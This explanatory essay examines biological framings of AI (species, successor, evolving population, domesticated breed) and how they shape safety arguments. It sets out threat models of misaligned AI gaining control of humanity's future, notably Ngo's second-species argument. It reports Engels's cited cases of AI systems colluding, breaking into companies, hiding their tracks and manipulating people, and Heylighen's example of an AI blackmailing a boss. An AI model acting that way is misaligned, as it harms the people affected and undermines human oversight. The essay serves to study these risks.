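# AI as a species, successor or evolutionary competitor: how these framings shape safety arguments and policy

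## What does it mean to call AI a species, a successor or an evolving population?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means both machines that do work otherwise requiring human thought and the engineering of those machines. People who write about its risks often take their vocabulary from biology, describing AI as a second species, humanity's successor, a population under natural selection, or a domesticated animal. These descriptions are framings, which emphasize some features of a thing and suggest certain conclusions. At least five separate claims underlie them. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a reader can accept any one and reject the others.

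### Five claims

One claim compares AI with a rival species. Humans have more power over the Earth than other animals do, largely because of their intelligence, so machines more intelligent than humans might end up with power over humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry the "gorilla problem", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, because the fate of gorillas now depends on people and the fate of people could come to depend on machines. The analogy does not require AI to be alive or to reproduce, but AI would have to share whatever gave humans their power over gorillas. People disagree about what that was and whether a machine could have it.

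Some writers who call AI humanity's successor are predicting that machines will one day hold the position humans hold now. Others welcome that prospect, or at least see nothing wrong with it, which makes their claim a value judgement that no finding in biology can settle. Older versions often combined the prediction with the value judgement by assuming that evolution progresses towards ever greater intelligence, so machines had to be its next stage. Boudry and Friederich call that picture of evolution outdated. Natural selection has no goal, and what evolves later is not necessarily better.

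Writers who say that AI systems are under natural selection usually mean it literally. Biologists define natural selection by abstract conditions that don't require DNA or cells, so researchers can check whether a population of AI systems meets them. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems developed under commercial competition meet them. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry predict that current trends may soon produce AI whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

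A fourth claim is that training an AI model resembles the evolution of the human species. Evolution changed human genes over many generations according to who left descendants, and training changes the numbers inside a model according to how well the model scores. Humans care about many things besides leaving descendants, so people use the comparison to guess whether a model will end up pursuing what its trainers scored it on. The analogy is between two processes, so it could hold even if no AI system ever reproduced.

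Boudry and Friederich compare present-day AI to a domesticated breed. The comparison is partly literal, because domestication is usually judged by who controls reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. It becomes an analogy when it suggests that AI will turn out mild and obedient, as spaniels did. Control over reproduction does not guarantee those traits. AI systems that an army selected for lethality would still be domesticated in the technical sense, and Boudry and Friederich warn readers not to equate "domesticated" with "safe".

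### Natural selection and breeding

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential statement of the conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ in their traits (variation), those differences must affect how well individuals survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). Each condition is necessary, and a population that meets all three will evolve by natural selection.

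Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic show how selection produces adaptation without a designer. Suppose a patient carries a million bacteria, ten of which have a mutation that protects them from the drug. One dose kills 999 in every 1,000 ordinary cells but none of the resistant ones. About 1,000 ordinary cells and ten resistant ones remain, so resistance has gone from one cell in 100,000 to roughly one in 100. The survivors divide until there are a million again, each passing its type to its daughter cells. A second dose leaves about 990 ordinary cells and 9,900 resistant ones. About nine in ten cells now resist the drug, although neither the bacteria nor the doctor aimed for that result.

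The result requires all three conditions. If all the cells were alike, the drug could not favor one type over another. If it killed cells at random, the two types would keep their shares, apart from chance changes. And if the daughters of resistant cells were no more likely than other cells to resist the drug, resistance would not build up from one dose to the next.

Fitness here means only how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with its rivals, not its health or merit. An antibiotic is a selection pressure on bacteria, meaning a feature of their environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Heredity need not be perfect. Occasional copying errors supply new variation for later rounds of selection, and anything as complicated as an eye takes many rounds to evolve.

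Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. In blind selection, nobody directs the process, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. In breeding, people choose which individuals reproduce, with some trait in mind. Charles Darwin, who opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, called this "methodical" selection. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, trace how he placed "unconscious" selection between the two. Here people keep the animals they like and unintentionally preserve other traits that come along with the ones they wanted. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues read Darwin as treating blind, unconscious and methodical selection as a continuum.

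Predictions about AI depend heavily on who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to favour organisms that protect themselves and seize resources, because those habits leave more descendants in almost any environment. Dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but Boudry and Friederich point out that owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. Fighting dogs also meet the conditions, but their breeders selected for aggression. We therefore can't predict much about which traits will spread in a population just from knowing that it evolves by selection. Animals that escape and choose their own mates go feral, and blind selection takes over again. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry matches selective breeding and blind selection to the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

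### How developers make, copy and use a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that predicts what comes next in a text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the model predicts passages from an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Developers later adjust the weights again so that the model more often gives answers that people or automatic checkers rate highly.

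The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly or train it further on new material to produce a "fine-tuned" version. A company may run thousands of copies at once. Developers turn the model into an agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, by building other software around it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, an article on medical imaging, lists an agent's parts as the model, tools such as other programs, system instructions that fix the agent's role and limits, and a memory. The agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result and repeats the cycle.

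Ordinary training changes one set of weights step by step, which does not look much like a population of parents and offspring. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the random starting weights can be read as a stock of variation from which training selects, but concedes that the cycle does not repeat, since nothing generates fresh variation on top of what training has built. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) likewise holds that single, monolithic models cannot produce heritable variation by themselves. If natural selection acts on AI, then, it acts mainly between systems, as people choose which ones to copy, alter and abandon, or inside populations that engineers set up for the purpose.

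### What would count as an individual, an offspring and an inherited trait?

The weights are the obvious candidate for what reproduces. An exact copy of a weights file is a perfect offspring, but selection needs variation, so fine-tuned versions matter more. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. IBM's Granite 3.1 model, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own.

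Traits in these model families are strongly heritable in Lewontin's sense. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) found that when developers fine-tuned a model that handles both images and text, the result was another such model 66% of the time, compared with 0.2% when they started from a text-only model.

The trees also differ from biological ones. Laufer and colleagues found that models resemble their siblings more closely than their parents. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a parent is one step away and a sibling is two. They conclude that changes are fast and directed, with licences drifting towards permissive terms, for instance, and language support towards English only. The "genes" in their study are closer to labels, though, because they compared the descriptive records that developers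 attach to models, not the models' weights or behaviour.

Text can also carry inherited traits while a model's weights stay fixed. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents the same model and varied only the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a task. The agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems. When one went bankrupt, it was replaced by an agent with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that instead charged for output length, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The second market rewarded short answers without penalizing wrong ones, so inaccuracy spread as a side effect, much as in Darwin's unconscious selection. Because the researchers arranged the copying themselves, the experiment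 shows that a prompt can serve as an inherited trait, but not how often prompts do so in real markets.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) to the list of things an AI system might pass on. Memory would look strangest to a biologist, because a new agent that starts with an older agent's notes inherits what that agent learned, and animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, distinguish Lamarckian evolution from Darwinian evolution, in which inherited behaviour stays fixed for life, and from "agent-directed" evolution, in which the system generates variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. They also treat an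 AI system's performance as the counterpart of biological fitness. That comparison holds only while whoever makes the copies chooses by performance, since a model that performs well but is never copied has a fitness of zero.

A product line, such as OpenAI's GPT series, fits least well. Boudry and Friederich observe that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself in competition with other models, although people call GPT-5 its successor. Developers mostly carry over designs, data and know-how from one product to the next, and rival companies borrow these from each other. Biologists call such borrowing between lineages horizontal transmission. It is common in bacteria, and the more of it there is, the less a family tree explains.

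Counting individual AIs is no easier than tracing their descent. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, takes its name from a grove in Utah of about 47,000 aspen trunks that share one root system and one set of genes, and so can be counted as one organism or thousands. Similarly, the individual in a chatbot might be one conversation, the model behind all conversations, or a model family that keeps its name and character through updates. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers favours the conversational thread, even when the service switches models partway through. However, Chalmers is asking where a mind might be, while the evolutionary question is what gets copied. A conversation could be the best candidate for a mind even if it is never copied.

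What counts as an evolutionary event depends on the unit chosen. When a company rewrites the system prompt for all its users overnight, the old population of prompts dies out but the population of weights stays the same. Anyone who says that AI is evolving therefore has to specify which population they mean.

### Do AI models form species?

Biologists have several definitions of a species, and AI models fit none of them well. The best known, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr made standard, groups together populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. AI models do not mate, and the closest equivalent is merging, in which developers combine the weights of two or more models into a new one. Merging normally requires models with the same internal layout, which looks a little like the barrier between species. But developers can also train any model on text that another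 model wrote, which can pass traits between models that can't be merged. Interbreeding is an imperfect test even for organisms. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues recount that Darwin thought fertility between two forms varied along a spectrum and could not separate species exactly.

A second approach defines a species by shared lineage, as a branch of the tree of life with its own ancestry. This definition fits the open model families on Hugging Face better than anything else in AI, but it fails even there. Cebrian found that about 60% of image-and-text models have no recorded parent. Some surely have parents that weren't recorded, since many such models contain an existing text model. Merged models have several parents, so their lineages form a network instead of separate branches.

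The ecological approach groups organisms by niche, meaning the role they fill and the resources they live on. A language model can tutor a child in one conversation while it repairs software in another, using the same weights and only a different system prompt, so sorting by niche would put one model into several species. It would also put unrelated models from rival companies into the same species when they compete for the same customers. AI systems also depend on a different kind of resource from organisms. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that humans decide, at least for now, which AI systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

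Some people use "species" as a forecast. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about *Evolvable AI*, applies the word to future systems that would meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. It gives no test for telling one AI species from another, but the forecast does not need one, because selection requires variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Bacteria in a patient, for example, would become resistant whatever counts as a species.

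## Where did these ways of speaking come from?

Writers were calling machines a species long before anyone built a computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius". Cellarius was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had gone there to farm sheep. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he got Darwin's book soon after he arrived and had already written a dialogue about it for the same newspaper.

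### Samuel Butler's machines

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler treated the history of technology as a family tree that began with the lever, the wedge and the screw. He wished someone would sort their descendants into genera and species, as naturalists do with animals, and he described the pocket watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler wrote that machines were changing far faster than animals or plants, and that engineers kept adding devices that let them regulate themselves. He expected this self-regulation to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He concluded that humans were building their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

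Butler expected the machines to treat people about as well as people treat useful livestock, because they would need people to feed and repair them. His letter still ends by demanding war to the death against the machines. It says that everyone who wishes the human species well should destroy every machine and go back to primitive life. He wrote that readers who called this impossible only proved that their servitude had already begun. That he counted disagreement as support for his case is one sign that he was joking.

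In the letter, Butler also acknowledged the obvious difficulty that machines do not have offspring, with a joke about a fertile union between two steam engines. He gave a better answer in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country without modern machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor there had persuaded the public that machines would supplant humanity, and the citizens had destroyed every machine in use for less than 271 years and outlawed further invention. In his treatise, the professor points out that nobody denies red clover has a reproductive system, even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. The bee is part of that system, and people could likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines.

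This argument still works for AI models because Lewontin's conditions do not depend on who does the copying. But unlike bees pollinating clover, AI developers have plans for what the next model should become. Butler's comparison shows that machines could reproduce with human help, but it leaves open whether humans would still choose which machines reproduced.

The professor in *Erewhon* fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which" machines "are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine, and wants his readers to act while they still can. Another Erewhonian writer replies that tools are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and better machines make people more capable. Butler had tried out this second view in 1865 in "Lucubratio Ebria", another letter to the Christchurch paper, collected posthumously in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914).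 He therefore made the case for machines both as rivals and as parts of ourselves, without committing himself to either view.

Some early readers thought that the machine chapters made fun of Darwin. Butler wrote to Darwin to assure him that they did not (Darwin Correspondence Project, "From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872"). He said he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. In the preface to the novel's second edition, he called the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". People who now quote Butler as a prophet are quoting an argument he offered as an example of bad reasoning. His intentions do not settle whether the argument is bad, and his points about clover and speed are better than a parody needed.

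### Turing, Dyson, Joy and Bostrom

The mathematician Alan Turing kept Butler's conclusion without relying on biology. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a lecture he gave in Manchester around 1951, he reasoned that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. His argument, like Stuart Russell's gorilla problem, depends on machines becoming more intelligent than people, not on their breeding or struggling for survival.

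Turing asked for neither a ban nor safeguards. In the lecture he mostly teased intellectuals, who he thought would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He said they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He was a little graver in a BBC radio talk of May 1951. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with them for a long time without seeing them get much cleverer. Like Butler, Turing thought the speed of change set machines apart from animals.

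Alan Turing made an early comparison between training a machine and evolution in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and then trying altered versions to see which learned better. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. This is breeding, because a person chooses between the versions, and Turing expected it to be quicker than evolution for that reason.

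In the following decades, people disagreed about whether to welcome a machine successor. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's children. But Elon Musk, in a 2014 tweet quoted at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

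The historian of technology George Dyson took Butler's title for his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). One of its central figures is Nils Barricelli, who used an early computer in Princeton in 1953 to run populations of numbers that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space in the machine's memory. Barricelli believed that complex organisms arise when simpler ones join together, and Dyson applied the idea to the internet. He thought people and computers were merging into a larger system with an intelligence that nobody had designed. His preface describes life as a game between humans, nature and machines. Dyson sides with nature, but adds that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines". He used the language of evolution to explain how technology develops and did not ask anyone to stop it.

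Bill Joy did. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when *Wired* magazine published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. He quoted Dyson's remark about nature, and he took from Moravec the claim that species almost never survive a meeting with superior competitors. Moravec's example was the joining of North and South America, after which northern mammals displaced most of the southern marsupials. (The traffic was not all one way. Opossums and armadillos went north and still live there.)

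Joy himself worried mainly about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a microscopic machine that can reproduce may turn a single mistake or malicious act into millions. That worry does not depend on intelligence, and it covers genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as AI. His remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that societies should give up certain lines of research altogether. He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, and he wanted inspections and a code of conduct for scientists to support relinquishment. Of the writers who have used the comparison with species, Joy came closest to seriously advocating what Butler's Cellarius had proposed.

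Butler and Joy had imagined machines defeating humans. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead imagined a future in which intelligent life flourishes but everything worth caring about disappears. He argued against the belief that evolution tends towards better forms of life, and described two ways evolution might go wrong once minds could run as software.

In one scenario, people have copied their minds onto computers and begin to replace parts of them with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently. A mind loses little by handing over its arithmetic, but the minds that hand over the most have a competitive advantage, and eventually there may be a highly productive economy with nobody conscious in it. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, art, friendship and love. Evolution may have favoured these activities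 because they advertised health or skill to potential mates and allies. If digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort, those that spent time on anything except work would leave fewer copies than those that only worked.

In both stories, competition is enough to produce the bad outcome, though nobody wants it and no machine has to be hostile. Bostrom therefore argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that can prevent threats to its own position. It might be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could tax or restrict the minds that cared only about multiplying. This would require control on an enormous scale. His argument also depends on selection among digital minds being strong and long-lasting, which nobody could check in 2004.

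### Tegmark, Engels and Pachocki

The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought the biological vocabulary to a wide readership with *Life 3.0* (2017). As he explained in an Ask Biologist podcast interview, also titled *Life 3.0*, bacteria are Life 1.0 because they cannot learn anything during their lives. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can, in effect, install new software in their minds, as Tegmark did when he learned English after growing up speaking Swedish. Life 3.0 would also be able to redesign its hardware. The book describes a dozen possible futures. In some, people live well alongside superintelligent machines, and in others, machines replace them. Tegmark invited readers to decide which future they wanted.

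By 2026 he was using the comparison to argue for stopping. In July he told the US news programme Democracy Now! that the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why humans are not the ones in cages, and he backed AI researchers who wanted to at least build a way to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had already called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

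In October 2026, Tegmark told the physicist and podcaster Brian Keating that superintelligent AI would be a new species, not just a tool. *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he defined a species as an entity that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and said that AI can obviously copy itself. He also imagined robots that clear land, build factories and make more robots.

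Tegmark had used almost the same words in *Life 3.0* to define life, which they fit better than they fit a species. A single bacterium preserves its complexity and copies itself, but it is not a species. The definition also leaves out variation and differences in reproduction, so an AI could meet it without being subject to natural selection. Tegmark's argument needs neither, because his main concern, as InternetUA reports it, is who would be in charge. People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, and they kill ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and the residents resisted, the robots might treat them as an obstacle without wishing them harm. He added that people who say humans will always stay in charge never explain how humans would control billions of faster and smarter machines.

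Josh Engels used the phrase "second species" in September 2026, shortly after leaving the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of highly capable AI. He told the BBC that AI is in some ways better thought of as a second species to which people are practically giving life than as a technology, according to *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать* (Лаврентьева, 2026), a report on the Russian state broadcaster's site. He said such a species might have values very different from ours and many ways of gradually depriving humanity of its influence.

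Engels had moved to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Engels has long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and that he wants developers to hold back capabilities until they know how to align them with human intentions. He called this worry "second species", but he based it on recent incidents rather than biology, citing cases in which AI systems had colluded, broken into companies, hidden their tracks and manipulated people. 刘 notes that many such behaviours appeared in stress tests that researchers had designed to provoke them.

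A week before Engels spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that readers quickly made part of the same discussion. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times and get a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully explain. He argues that because this process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, nobody should assume the system will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. The essay never calls AI a species and makes no claim about natural selection. If anything, Pachocki uses "alien" to warn against expecting AI to resemble any creature we know.

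The species language came from other writers. Five days later, 虎嗅网's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, opened with Pachocki's essay and then said that humans were no longer the smartest species on Earth. It used two comparisons from the economics blogger Noah Smith, likening AI to a tiger in the house and the human future to that of Native Americans after Europeans arrived.

Pachocki's proposals fall between a halt and business as usual. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he wants widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The best argument he knows for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

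Sceptics see a conflict of interest in warnings like this. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, believes the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The industry did not invent that story, since Butler, Turing and Bostrom had no AI products to sell. But a developer can cite the danger as a reason to keep building, as Pachocki does, even while asking for rules that would bind his own company.

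The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prefers to speak of a competitor. According to Fortune, he said in October 2025 that building machines that are far smarter than people and have "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a rival to humanity. The condition about goals matters because Bengio's research programme aims to build AI that can answer scientific questions without goals to protect.

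### Evolution as an advertisement

Evolutionary language can also make AI sound welcome. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) start from what biologists call major transitions, such as the one in which single cells joined to form animals. They expect highly general AI to arrive similarly, through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any one model can alone, and ask how people should organise and govern these societies. Dyson had earlier given much the same account of the internet. Symbiosis sounds kinder than rivalry, but the units that join together in a major transition can lose a good deal, as most cells in an animal's body have lost the chance to found a lineage of their own.

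Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has promoted AI by comparing it to a species and has since warned against much of what the comparison suggests. In April 2024, a few weeks after he became head of Microsoft's new AI division, he told a TED conference that AI was best understood as "something like a new digital species". He asked the audience not to take the phrase too literally, but defended it on the grounds that AI systems converse, remember, have personalities, show creativity and can make simple plans, which no mere tool had ever done. He predicted that people would come to see them as companions, a product his company already sold. The talk was optimistic, but in the discussion afterwards Suleyman also named autonomy and unsupervised self-improvement as thresholds to approach with great care.

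In August 2025 he published "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", an essay about what he calls seemingly conscious AI. Such a system would show every outward sign of consciousness without, in his view, being conscious. He thought developers could build it within two or three years from existing technology. He urged companies not to combine its ingredients, which include memory, an empathetic personality, planning and autonomy, in ways that make a product look like a person. Otherwise, he argued, many users would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. Several of those ingredients had appeared in the TED talk as reasons for calling AI a species.

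In a second essay, "Towards Humanist Superintelligence", published in November 2025, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would pursue very capable AI for particular purposes such as medicine, with limits on its autonomy and humans firmly in control. He had also wanted limits in 2024, so his policy changed less than his imagery did. He still promoted the technology, but now as something that serves people and has no claims of its own.

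The reaction he feared came within a year. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an essay for the website UnHerd about whether AI is the next phase of evolution. According to Conspicuous Cognition's *Are We Building Conscious AI Servants?*, Dawkins had spent three days talking to a copy of Anthropic's model Claude, which he named Claudia, and had ended up telling it that it was conscious whether it knew it or not.

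## Does the "second species" argument show that smarter AI is dangerous?

Tegmark and Engels gave short versions of an argument that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had named and set out in full in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ngo expects AI to become better than people at the tasks by which they control the world, such as running complex societies and using advanced technology. If it does not want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo divided this "second species" argument into four claims. He thought there was a significant chance, without a concerted effort to prevent it, that all four would come true:

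1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
4. Systems like these would gain control of humanity's future.

The comparison with other species supports the fourth claim fairly well but offers very little support for the second and third. So it does not show on its own that smarter AI is dangerous, because a system with no goals of its own might never use its advantage against anyone.

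Ngo bases the two middle claims on how developers train AI. He argues that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that some of the resulting goals may grow larger in scope once a system leaves training. He also argues that human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Ngo was most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, in each case assuming the claims before it. Even modest doubts about each claim compound. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 41%. At 50% each, the conclusion's probability falls to about 6%, which is still high for a catastrophe.

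In *Gentleness and the artificial other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues from one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, to the conclusion that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" and uses it to prompt an intuition when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. When he argues the case at length, he needs six premises, about matters such as commercial incentives and the difficulty of alignment, and he doesn't mention species in any of them.

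### What the comparison supports

The gorillas in Stuart Russell's gorilla problem are useful evidence that strength and a head start do not protect a species from a cleverer one. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes a 2015 talk in which Nick Bostrom made a related point in response to the common suggestion that we could just switch a dangerous AI off. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals never switched off humanity, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent machine could. This is an argument for the fourth claim, since it concerns who would win a conflict if there were one.

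Whether AI and humans would come into conflict depends on their goals, and the word "species" can mislead here. Animals want food and safety, so anyone who imagines AI as a second species is already imagining something with wants. Ngo wrote that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence, and that they would have got nowhere without that drive. He conceded that his arguments about AI goals might rely too much on anthropomorphism, but said it is very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems.

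### Harder cases from biology

Intelligence is a poor predictor of which animals dominate others. AI Impacts points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense. Less intelligent animals can also destroy more intelligent ones. Brown tree snakes, which reached Guam by accident in the 1940s or soon after, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, including its crow. They were able to do this because they could climb and hunt at night, and the birds had no defences against them. The phrase "cognitive abilities" is also vague, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people.

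Humans may owe their position less to individual brainpower than to culture, the ability to store what they learn and pass it on. This objection, which AI Impacts also lists, changes Ngo's argument more than it refutes it. If culture made the difference, the argument should focus on how well AI systems accumulate and share knowledge. They start with much of what humans have written, and identical copies can all receive the same update. Ngo expected copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter in moving from human-level AI to superintelligence.

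Most species that meet do not fight to the death. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among grazing gelada monkeys and leave their young alone, apparently because hunting rodents is easier in the monkeys' company. People look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore nearly all plankton. A much more capable AI might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater capability would make it easier both to get rid of people and to work around them.

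These cases are only partly reassuring about extinction. Most pairs of species hardly compete, so counting all pairs makes disaster look rarer than it is among those that do. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. Indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest plants and animals that nobody set out to harm. Useful animals are safe only while they stay useful, and the number of working horses collapsed after engines took over their jobs. The cases also don't rebut Ngo's fourth claim, which is about control, since honeybees benefit from their arrangement with people but have no say in it.

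AI systems might also have no common interest as a group. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, which assumes that a species can want something collectively. Humans never agreed on a policy towards gorillas. Farmers, loggers and hunters each pursued their own ends, often competing with one another, and the gorillas lost their forests anyway. Divisions among AI systems would therefore not automatically protect people, but they would help if people could use some systems to keep others in check, which gorillas could never do with humans.

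### Did evolution create the drive to dominate?

Several critics think proponents of the argument confuse intelligence with motivation. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In humans, reasoning comes with a wish to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A machine built another way could reason without wanting those things.

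The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), writing that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, just as horns don't. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. People who seek power are rarely the cleverest. Boudry and Friederich likewise write that two equally smart entities could have completely different aims, or none.

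This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently clever machine must become a tyrant. It is a weaker answer to the gorilla problem. The elephants show that intelligent animals need not dominate members of their own species, but humans did not take the gorillas' forests out of a desire to rank above gorillas. They wanted timber and farmland. An AI could harm people in the same way with no instinct for dominance at all, provided it wanted something that people were using. (Some writers also reply that AI is itself under natural selection, which is a separate argument.)

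*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the objection a fuller biological basis. A living thing must constantly rebuild its own parts or die. Evolution has therefore given organisms internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, such as the sense of taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that all value starts with such mechanisms and that language models have nothing like them. If the power fails, a model stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply. Its goals come from users, and developers keep the systems that users find helpful, so he expects selection to make AI submissive, even sycophantic.

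Heylighen and Pinker disagree about how intelligence relates to values. Pinker treats them as separate. His view is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models, because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. He says a model asked to maximize paperclip production would never suggest feeding people into the factory.

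Heylighen adds that no machine could pursue a single goal by working out every consequence. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and the real world has no limit on what might happen next. But people seek power without listing every obstacle, and chess programs beat grandmasters without examining every game. An AI doesn't have to plan perfectly to be dangerous, only better than its opponents. One of Heylighen's own examples also shows how a harmless goal can lead to harmful means. An AI trying to save a user's job might dig up material to blackmail the user's boss with, though he expects guardrails to prevent this.

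### AI as a resource

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct, rather than as a creature. He asks what people can build with it and how they should organise it, and thinks "what will the AI want?" is the wrong question to start with.

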